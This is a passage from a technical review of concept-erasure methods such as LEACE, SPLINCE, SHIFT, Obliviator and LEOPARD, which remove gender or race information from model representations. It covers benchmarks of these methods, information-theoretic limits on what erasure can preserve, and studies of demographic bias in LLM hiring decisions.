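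A logistic regression trained on the same faces wouldn't find this rule. There are a quarter as many people the rule gets wrong (old women and young men) as people it gets right, but they are four times as far from zero. The gains and losses therefore cancel, and the regression minimizes its loss by giving everyone a probability of 50%. A probe of this kind can thus score at chance even when a better threshold would not. He and colleagues make a similar point about the AUC. Here, a random man has a higher remaining number than a random woman 64% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

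The fairness guarantee is similarly limited. If h is guarded, every linear score has the same average for men and women, but demographic parity can still fail. In this example, the last layer labels 80% of the men and 20% of the women as old.

### Classifiers with more than two classes

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examined what a classifier built on guarded representations can reveal through its answers. They call h log-linearly guarded if

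(lowest loss of a constant guess) − (lowest loss of a log-linear classifier) < ε

for some small ε. Log-linear classifiers include logistic regression and its version for several classes, softmax.

For a task with two classes, they proved that the model's answers reveal no more about gender than a linear probe could get from h. A two-class last layer draws one straight boundary through h, so anyone who guesses gender from the answers is using that boundary as a gender classifier. If no such boundary predicts gender, the answers can't predict it either.

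The proof assumes that h is guarded against classifiers that output only two probability values, one on each side of a boundary. LEACE doesn't ensure this, as the 80% rule shows. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy. If men and women are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, the shares of men and women that a two-class model labels old can differ by at most 2ε. In the thousand faces, ε is 0.3 and the difference is exactly 0.6. The 2ε limit is essentially the one Edwards and Storkey proved in 2015, applied to linear classifiers.

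The result no longer holds with more classes. Suppose again that two numbers in h have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, with all four combinations of signs equally common, so that h is linearly guarded. A model that predicts one of four age bands could give each combination its own band. Two of the bands would then contain only men and the other two only women, so the predicted band would reveal the person's gender. The model can do this because picking the highest of four scores is not a linear operation, even though each score is linear in h.

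Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. They first trained ordinary classifiers to tell apart the occupations in each of 15 random pairs, and found that the predictions revealed far less about gender than the original representations did. They then trained classifiers specifically to leak gender through their labels. With four to eight labels, these classifiers revealed gender almost perfectly.

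That second experiment used arbitrary labels chosen to reveal gender, so it shows that such a leak is possible, but not how much an ordinary classifier for 28 occupations would reveal. Still, earlier papers had assumed that a linear last layer could not recover information that linear removal had taken out. That assumption is wrong for most occupation classifiers, models that predict one of several age bands, and language models, which choose among thousands of tokens.

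### Preserving the link with the task

LEACE doesn't take the task into account, so it may weaken features that are useful for predicting y. In the thousand faces, the covariance between the first number in h and age falls from 1 to 0.64. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed SPLINCE, which adds a second requirement. It looks for the projection P that changes h least while satisfying

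Cov(Ph, z) = 0 and Cov(Ph, y) = Cov(h, y).

SPLINCE's first condition is the one for linear guardedness, and its second keeps every number's covariance with the task label unchanged. When both labels have two values, one direction in the whitened representations varies with gender and another with age. SPLINCE maps the first direction to zero and leaves the second unchanged, along with everything at right angles to both.

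The table compares three projections on the thousand faces. It omits young women and young men because they are the mirror images of old men and old women.

| Method | Old men | Old women | Covariance of h with age | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.6) | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0.29, −0.18) | (1.18, −0.71) | (0.47, −0.28) | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0.4, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (0.64, 0) | 1.36 |
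| SPLINCE | (0.63, 0.38) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.6) | 2.13 |

SPLINCE restores the covariance with age but changes h more. All three methods keep the same single quantity, a − 0.6g, and differ only in its scale and its direction in the representation, so the old women are always four times as far from zero as the old men.

This is why the choice of method can make no difference after retraining. Suppose two projections, P_1 and P_2, flatten the same directions. Applying P_2 to h changes it only along those directions, which P_1 ignores, so P_1 P_2 h = P_1 h. A last layer with weights w on the first representation therefore gives the score

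w · P_1 h = w · P_1 (P_2 h) = (P_1ᵀ w) · P_2 h.

The right-hand side is a last layer on the second representation, with weights P_1ᵀ w. A last layer can therefore compute the same set of scores from either representation, and if its weights are unrestricted, training gives the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues proved this for LEACE and SPLINCE, and the same argument applies to mean projection. When papers report different accuracies for these methods with a newly trained, unpenalized last layer, the difference must therefore come from something other than the projection, such as incomplete training.

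LEACE and SPLINCE do differ if training penalizes large weights, which is a common way to prevent overfitting. To give an old man a score of 2 in the example, the last layer needs a weight of 5 after LEACE, but weights with a total length of 2.7 after SPLINCE. The same penalty therefore suppresses age less after SPLINCE. In this simple example, an engineer could get the same benefit by reducing the penalty. But when h contains hundreds of numbers, SPLINCE has the advantage of specifically protecting the directions related to the task.

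They also differ if the last layer stays fixed. After SPLINCE, the scores of any fixed linear layer have the same covariance with y as before, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. A third case is removal in the middle of a network, because the later layers are nonlinear and their outputs depend on the points' positions after removal. SPLINCE has an advantage in these settings, and Holstege and colleagues report that it preserved task information better than earlier methods on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a test of whether language models link pronouns to stereotypical occupations.

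SPLINCE becomes less practical as the association gets stronger. In the two-number example, it stretches what LEACE leaves of age, and any noise in that direction, by a factor of 1 / (1 − beta²). This factor is 1.6 for the thousand faces and 5.3 when beta is 0.9. If gender determined age completely, no solution could meet both requirements. The stretching may also help explain why Holstege and colleagues saw failures when they applied SPLINCE over several layers, since LEACE has a milder form of the same problem.

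Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead change h before the removal. They use LEACE to measure how much two attributes interfere:

interference of z with y = 1 − (how well a probe predicts y after removing z) / (how well it did before).

They then train a transformation of h that reduces the interference, and apply an existing removal method to the result. This raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 21.9 points with about the same leakage, which suggests that encoders often mix attributes more than necessary. But some interference comes from the labels. In the thousand faces, h stores age and gender as two separate numbers, yet a linear regression explains all the variation in age before LEACE and 64% afterward, so the interference is 0.36.

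## 2024 to 2026: finding and removing gender in language models

LEACE and SPLINCE use examples labeled for gender to find which direction to remove. As with the extreme split EB1, this can't work if gender and the task label always coincide, because removing one would also remove the other. Since 2024, researchers working with language models have tried to identify gender using information from outside the task's data.

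### Rewriting h as features that people can name

A single number in a language model's representation usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, so people can rarely say what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites h as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. It calculates how strong each feature is,

f = max(0, Wh + b),

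and uses these strengths to rebuild the representation:

ĥ = f_1 v_1 + ... + f_m v_m + c.

Each v_i is a direction in the representation, and there are many more features than numbers in h. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f_1 + ... + f_m).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes strong features, which pushes most of them to zero. The training data has no labels for the concepts the features should represent. One feature might be active on "she" and "her" and another on words about hospitals. People work out what each feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest.

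Researchers switch off feature i by setting f_i to zero, which changes h to h − f_i v_i. This changes h only for texts in which the feature is active, whereas a projection alters every representation that has a component along v_i.

### Professors who are all men and nurses who are all women

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to correct a classifier trained on data in which all the professors were male and all the nurses were female, so gender could not be separated from profession. The data came from Bias in Bios, and the classifier was a linear one trained on the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

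Probe-based removal can't help when all the professors in the training biographies are men and all the nurses are women, because a probe trained on them to detect gender also detects profession. Engineers can't retrain the last layer on a balanced subset either, because that subset would need female professors and male nurses.

A person can still tell a feature for "she" from a feature for hospitals. The method, SHIFT, relies on this:

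1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training biographies, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Read the passages that activate each of these features, and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same skewed biographies.

Switching off every feature in turn would be slow, so in step 1 the researchers multiplied each feature's strength by the average gradient of the loss at ten points between full strength and zero. This gave 67 features from different parts of the model. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.

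The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced biographies. The gender column counts "professor" as a guess that the person is a man, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
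| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The classifier's accuracy for each group can be calculated from the first two columns. Before removal, it was right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses, who don't fit the pattern in its training data. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%. Retraining could easily have brought the bias back, because gender still predicted profession perfectly in the biographies used for it. Presumably it didn't because the remaining features gave the classifier little to learn from except profession.

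The concept bottleneck, which also needs no balanced data, did worse than SHIFT. It lets the classifier see only how similar h is to each of a list of concept vectors. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to the model's neurons, but could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels from the balanced set to choose which neurons to switch off, much of the bias remained.

The team later repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, and the results were more mixed. Switching off 43 features made the answers almost independent of gender, but profession accuracy was only 76.0% and worst-group accuracy 50.0%. The concept bottleneck scored 90.2% and 86.7%. SHIFT scored higher only after retraining, with 95.0% and 92.9%, so removing the features must have damaged other things besides the classifier's use of gender.

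### Deleting "he" and "she" works too

SHIFT's success on the biographies may have depended on a few obvious words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, found that switching off gender features in Pythia's embedding layer alone raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%. Also switching off features in later layers raised it only to 88%. The embedding layer turns each word or piece of a word into a vector before the model takes any context into account, so these features can respond only to particular words.

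*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separately tested two groups of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had switched off. Switching off only the 10 in the embedding layer gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, while switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, without any autoencoder, gave 93.7% and 89.2%, as good as SHIFT with retraining.

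That last comparison makes deletion look slightly better than it should, because the 93.7% comes from a classifier on the model's layer 1. On layer 4, where Marks and colleagues trained theirs, deletion gave 86.5%. The main criticism is still convincing. The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from pronouns, so a method that removes pronouns will do well on this test even if it can't handle subtler cues.

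Deleting words also requires knowing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues intended SHIFT to work even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but their experiment is weak evidence that it does, because they had created the association with gender themselves.

### Benchmarks for feature removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. Either a language model takes the place of the human reader, or a probe for the unwanted attribute selects the features. The score, called spurious correlation removal (SCR), is

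SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before),

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies on balanced data before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. Marks and colleagues' result with Pythia, before retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The tests also showed that a perfect association doesn't determine which attribute a classifier will use. Classifiers built on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those built on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. For professors and nurses, the Gemma classifiers' answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. With larger training batches, the match with gender fell below 55%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had to reverse the task for Gemma, removing profession to improve the classification of gender.

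Better autoencoders seemed to help. A single autoencoder of a newer type reached 90% on Pythia, more than the whole set of older ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from autoencoders specialized in rare concepts.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Most types got worse at spurious correlation removal (SCR) as they grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The researchers suspect that a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept such as gender into many narrow features, so switching off a few leaves the rest active. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored best and generally improved with size.

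These rankings may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the tests in *SAEBench*, which Chanin had helped develop, and recommended that researchers stop using SCR. When SCR switched off 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoders were trained for longer. Chanin also built artificial representations from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder. With ten features switched off, it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse, and the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64.

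One likely reason is that a perfect autoencoder stores an attribute in one feature, so switching off ten or more features also removes unrelated information. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against the benchmark than against switching off well-chosen features. However, Chanin cites other comparisons in which simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering a model's behavior.

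Feature removal has had some success beyond the biographies. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma-2-9B by switching off selected features. The model could still recognize which group a name suggested, so it could keep encoding the attribute while using it less. Choosing features with a large estimated effect on the output worked best for professions, while choosing features correlated with the attribute worked best for education levels.

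In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient calculations used to find the features with a linear regression that is penalized for using many features. They report that this takes much less computation and gives similar accuracy when a classifier has to work on a new kind of data.

### Hiring decisions

Companies have begun to use language models to screen job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that signaled race and gender. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

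With short, simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B then favored Black candidates over White ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 before. The racial gap was 6 to 9 points for the three commercial models. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates and women. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial ones.

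Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either one.

They next edited the open models from inside. To find the directions for race and gender, they used a separate set of artificial scenarios, so they didn't need labeled résumés. At each layer, let r_1 and r_0 be the average representations for two groups, such as men and women, and σ the standard deviation of each number in h. The direction is

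u = (r_1 − r_0) / σ, rescaled to length 1,

and the edit is

h ← h − (h · u − t) u, with t = (r_1 · u + r_0 · u) / 2.

The edit applies to every word at every layer. It is close to mean projection, but it moves representations to the midpoint between the groups instead of to zero. If representations of men average 7 along u and those of women average 5, the edit sets every value to 6. Setting every value to zero would change h far more, and in early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

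The edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by σ usually turns u away from the line that joins the two averages. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4) after the edit, which a linear probe could detect. Karvonen and Marks aimed for fairer decisions and did not try to erase every trace of race and gender.

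By that standard the edit worked well. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names and suggested race only through membership in a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory. Deleting names would not have helped there. Average acceptance rates in the simple settings changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost in general ability, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, depended on the model:

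| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

This is stronger evidence that a model uses race or gender than most of the medical studies could offer. The résumés in each pair differed only in what they suggested about the candidate's race or gender, so a consistent gap shows that the model used that information. The edit nearly closed the gap without retraining. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) includes a control in a similar experiment on approval decisions. Directions computed from pairs of White and Black names could turn a model's approvals into denials, while directions computed from two sets of names of the same race were much less effective.

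The source of the preference is less clear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused it, but similar gaps remained after they deleted that language. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models given Japanese résumés and prompts, even when the models were instructed to ignore names and gender. The paper suggests that the preference comes from how developers align current models, that is, train them to behave as intended. Neither study traces it to an association in the training data.

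The hiring tests were still simpler than real recruitment. They typically had no detailed job description, and they covered only Black and White candidates and two genders. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make the edit, so a company that uses a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

### Removal without gender labels

Artificial scenarios come with labels because researchers write the scenarios themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried to do without labels by using what people write about themselves. Their data come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task is to predict from a question and an answer whether readers found the answer helpful. Many users also write a short profile, which may mention a job, university or native language.

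The method, H-SAL, works like SAL but uses a representation of the profile instead of the attribute's labels. It removes the k directions in h that vary most with the profiles. One removal can cover several attributes because a profile may contain hints about all of them.

The table shows the TPR gap between men and women in percentage points, averaged over three language models and combined for helpful and unhelpful answers. H-SAL removed 50 directions, and the control removed 50 random directions. The last column gives accuracy in percent before and after H-SAL.

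| Site | No removal | Random directions | SAL with gender labels | H-SAL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7 → 54.3 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7 → 53.3 |
| Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8 → 58.1 |
| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 54.3 → 52.4 |

H-SAL had little effect on gender. It halved a small gap on Mathematics, but on Super User it did little better than removing random directions. The test is also weak, because even before removal the classifiers were not much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The gender labels came from matching users' display names against baby names registered in England and Wales since 1996, which must have mislabeled some people on an international site.

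The results were much better for other attributes. On Stack Overflow, H-SAL reduced the gap between countries from 11.5 points to 2.0, while SAL, using country labels, reduced it to 3.4. For users' reputation on the site, both methods reduced a gap of 8.6 points to 0.3 or less. Shao and colleagues suggest that a profile contains more detail than a label. But H-SAL also removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only as many as each label required, which may explain part of H-SAL's advantage. Across all the tests, H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points, and SAL by at most 1.3.

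The method depends on the profile and h sharing the same information about gender. If they mainly share something else, such as expertise in a subject, H-SAL will remove that and leave gender in place. Shao and colleagues derived a minimum for the correlation between h and the attribute. If the relevant directions line up perfectly, and a is the correlation between h and the profile and b the correlation between the profile and the attribute, the minimum is

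ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

or zero if this is negative. When a and b are both 0.9, the correlation between h and the attribute must be at least 0.62. When both are 0.7, the formula guarantees nothing, even though the profile is still strongly correlated with both.

Engineers can choose k without gender labels by looking for a sharp drop in how strongly successive directions vary with the profiles, or by setting a limit on the loss of accuracy. They still need some gender labels to measure the TPR gap and find out whether H-SAL has halved it, as on Mathematics, or widened it, as on Stack Overflow.

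## 2023 to 2026: removal that also withstands nonlinear probes

LEACE and the other linear methods hide an attribute only from linear probes. For example, a small neural network still recovered gender from word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP.

Suppose h is a single number that equals 0 for all 500 women, −1 for 250 men and +1 for the other 250 men. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave h unchanged, and a logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being a man. But a network with two hidden units can compute

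|h| = max(0, h) + max(0, −h),

which is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

To withstand every probe, a method must give h the same distribution for men and women, not just the same average. This makes h and z statistically independent, so h contains no information about gender.

### Kernel removal

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* applies linear removal to nonlinear features of h. In the example, adding h² as a second feature would put the women at (0, 0) and the men at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The averages would then differ, so a linear method could find the difference and remove the second feature.

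A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two such lists of features without writing the lists out, which makes very long lists manageable. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features. R-LACE's contest between a probe and a projection uses representations only through their dot products, so a kernel can replace those dot products. Computing this exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the researchers approximated the features with a shorter list.

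Kernel probes could identify gender with more than 99% accuracy after linear removal. Kernel removal stopped probes that used the same kernel, but probes with other kernels could still recover gender.

The example suggests two reasons. The first is that removing the second feature leaves the first, h itself, which a probe can square again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) make the general point in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the method protects only against probes that are linear in the kernel's features. The second reason is that people usually need the result as an ordinary representation. No number equals 1 and has a square of 0, so the researchers had to train a network to find the representation whose features come closest to the edited ones.

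### Gradient-based projection

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, went back to INLP's procedure of training a probe, moving every representation onto its boundary and repeating. Their probe is a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. If f(h) is its score, positive for "man" and negative for "woman", each round of iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) applies

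h ← h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²,

where the gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. With a linear probe, this is exactly INLP's projection.

Suppose the women in the example are clustered around 0, and the probe's score is |h| − 0.5. A man at 1 has a score of 0.5 and moves to 0.5. A woman at 0.1 has a score of −0.4 and also moves to 0.5. Everyone below zero moves to −0.5. If the women are evenly split around zero, each point has equal numbers of men and women, so gender can no longer be predicted from h.

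The formula moves a person's representation further the more confidently the probe classifies their gender. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead shrinks almost to zero when the probe's classification is confident and correct.

On GloVe word vectors, a classifier with a Gaussian kernel identified gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 92.5% to 96.2% after INLP, R-LACE and kernel removal. On the dialect tweets, IGBP lowered a probe's accuracy on race from 75.7% to 56.5% and the TPR gap from 30.2 points to 9.2, while sentiment accuracy fell by one point.

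That is a good tradeoff for fairness, but 69.9% is far from complete removal. Each round makes one particular network fail, and there is no guarantee that the next one will fail too. Larger probes narrowed the TPR gap only slightly more. IGBP also slows a deployed model, because each new representation must pass through the whole series of probes.

### Matching distributions with a projection

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compares the distributions directly. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

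MMD² = (average k between two men) + (average k between two women) − 2 × (average k between a man and a woman).

Here k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. In the one-number example, with a kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. With this kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

LEOPARD looks for an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions of h. It trains U to minimize

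γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD² between Ph for men and Ph for women.

The first term keeps the columns of U orthonormal. Results improved when an orthogonal version of LEACE first removed the difference in averages.

The method assumes that all the information about gender lies in a limited set of directions, which a projection can remove. When this is false, the projection has to remove a lot of other information too. In the one-number example, the projection could only keep h or delete it.

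BERT represents each biography in Bias in Bios as a vector with 768 dimensions. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, a probe identified gender with 55.9% accuracy, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group, but occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On the tweets, LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions. The probe's accuracy on race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

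Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a neural network to spread out the representations within each group. They did better on the tweets, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. They did worse on the biographies, lowering occupation accuracy to 55.6% and 51.4%. This may be because gender and occupation are harder to separate in BERT than race and sentiment were in the tweet encoder, which had already been fine-tuned for sentiment.

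### Reshaping the representation gradually

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, can change h nonlinearly. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear features of h and features of z. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if h and z are independent. For a binary attribute, HSIC is MMD² times a constant, so Obliviator and LEOPARD have the same target.

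Let h be the original representation and h_i the version at the start of round i. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small network that turns h_i into a new representation g, minimizing HSIC(g, z) − a HSIC(g, h) − b HSIC(g, h_i) − c HSIC(g, y), where a, b and c are weights.
2. Consider only functions of g that have no covariance with z. Find the ones that vary most with h, h_i and y, and use their values as the representation for the next round.

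The terms with the task label y are optional. Without them, the method relies on h and h_i to preserve the information the task needs. The second step makes useful information more prominent, so the next network is less likely to discard it. When Akbari and colleagues tried a single step instead, with a network of one or four hidden layers, the probes' accuracy on gender stopped falling before it reached chance.

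On the tweets and biographies, Obliviator lowered the probes' accuracy to about chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance. The last part of the removal was the slowest. With BERT and no occupation labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

Because the change is gradual, Akbari and colleagues could also measure how much task accuracy is lost as removal proceeds. They trained new probes and a new task classifier at successive rounds, which gives a curve of task accuracy against removal. The table shows sentiment accuracy, in percent, at points on four such curves, for tweets with different associations between race and sentiment.

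| Beta | Before removal | Race probe at 75% | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 0.2 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 0.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 0.6 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

With balanced data, removing race information barely reduces sentiment accuracy. When the data is skewed (beta = 0.6), lowering the probe's accuracy from 75% to 55% reduces sentiment accuracy by nearly 13 points, because signs of sentiment are also signs of race and the method has to remove them too.

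By the last column, the TPR gap was between 9 and 11 points for every beta, down from between 14 and 38. It did not reach zero even with balanced data, because removing race from the tweets as a whole doesn't remove it within each class.

### Do stronger models lose less?

Akbari and colleagues plotted occupation accuracy against gender removal for four language models on the biographies. GPT-2's curve was similar to BERT's, while two more capable models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B, lost less occupation accuracy for the same amount of removal. When the removal used occupation labels, gender prediction from DeepSeek's representations fell to chance with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy.

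Their explanation is that stronger models keep different kinds of information better separated, so a method can hide gender while losing less information about occupation. On this view, much of that loss comes from how a particular model organizes information rather than from a real-world link between gender and occupation.

The idea is plausible, since the biographies and labels were the same for all four models. But Akbari and colleagues inferred the better separation from the curves themselves. The models' representations also differ in length, from 768 to 4,096 numbers, and BERT's come from a single special token, while the others are averages over all the tokens in the text.

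Later tests only partly fit the explanation. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, occupation accuracy after applying Obliviator was roughly 50% to 70% for DeepSeek and 56% to 61% for BERT, at about the same level of gender leakage. BERT's higher figure comes from the version of Obliviator that uses occupation labels. If the same is true for DeepSeek, the stronger model, then it lost less accuracy than BERT with the labels but more without them.

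### The most that can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information any method could preserve. Let h′ be the representation after removal. If h′ is independent of z, then

I(h′; h) ≤ H(h given z).

The left side is the information that h′ retains about h. The right side is the uncertainty about h that remains once gender is known.

In the one-number example, h carries 1.5 bits of information. Once gender is known, h carries 0 bits for women and 1 bit for men, an average of 0.5 bits. To remove all information about gender, a method must therefore discard at least 1 of the 1.5 bits. More generally, a method that keeps u bits must leak at least u − H(h given z) bits about the attribute. Keeping all 1.5 bits here would leak the full bit about gender.

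Reaching the limit can require randomness. A random rule could send the men at −1 to a point A, the men at +1 to a point B, and each woman to A or B by a coin flip. Men and women would then be equally common at both points, and exactly 0.5 bits of information would survive. A fixed rule has to send all the women to the same point, so it would have to send all the men there too, which would leave no information.

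The paper constructs its removal functions from couplings, which pair up the distributions of two groups. The best coupling has the lowest entropy. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. In the paper's experiments, these functions reached the theoretical limit and outperformed earlier methods on several datasets, including one with GPT-4 representations.

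The theory assumes that the representation h has a finite number of possible values and that no value occurs in more than one group. This is reasonable for word vectors, because a vocabulary is finite. It is less helpful for photographs, because a new face will almost always have a representation outside that finite set.

Under these assumptions, the unavoidable loss equals the entropy of the attribute, which is at most 1 bit for gender. That is a small loss for a representation with hundreds of numbers, but it could still ruin a classifier whose task has two equally common labels, because that task also needs only 1 bit.

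### Reconstructing everything except gender

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, aims for this limit with a conditional autoencoder. One network, e, turns h into a shorter representation h′ = e(h). A second network, d, tries to rebuild h from h′ and the person's recorded gender. Training minimizes

average of ‖h − d(h′, z)‖² + λ HSIC(h′, z).

Since d receives gender separately, h′ doesn't need to contain it. The first term makes h′ keep everything else, and the second penalizes any information about gender that remains in h′. Training requires gender labels but no task labels, and applying e to a new person requires neither.

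The reason for using reconstruction is that when h′ is independent of z,

I(h′; h) = H(h given z) − H(h given h′ and z).

If d reconstructs h perfectly, the last term is zero and h′ retains as much information as the limit allows. The paper therefore proves that perfect reconstruction and independence together are sufficient for complete removal with no avoidable loss. Independence alone prevents any probe from recovering the attribute, but a constant h′ would also be independent, and perfect reconstruction guarantees that the rest of the information survives.

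The proof assumes that h is determined by z and other information u, that u is independent of z, and that different combinations of u and z give different values of h. The one-number example breaks the second assumption, because the men have two possible values and the women only one. If half the women were at 0 and half at 3, e could send −1 and 0 to one point and +1 and 3 to another, and d could rebuild every value from the point and the person's gender.

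It also fails for the thousand faces, because age is associated with gender. The researchers gradually strengthened such an association in a simulation with a four-valued attribute. A probe performed near chance throughout, and h′ lost information mainly about the part of u that was associated with the attribute.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach these conditions. The networks learn from a limited sample and may settle on a poor solution. Obliviator has the same weakness, and Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear removal as an open problem.

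The table gives results, in percent, for frozen BERT representations of the biographies. The probes differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. Always guessing the larger group would score about 54% on gender.

| Paper | Method | Probe for gender | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander and colleagues | No removal | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| | INLP | 95.8 | 75.7 |
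| | R-LACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| | Kernel removal | 97.4 | 78.2 |
| | IGBP | 69.7 | 78.8 |
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | No removal | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| | FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| | KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| | LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
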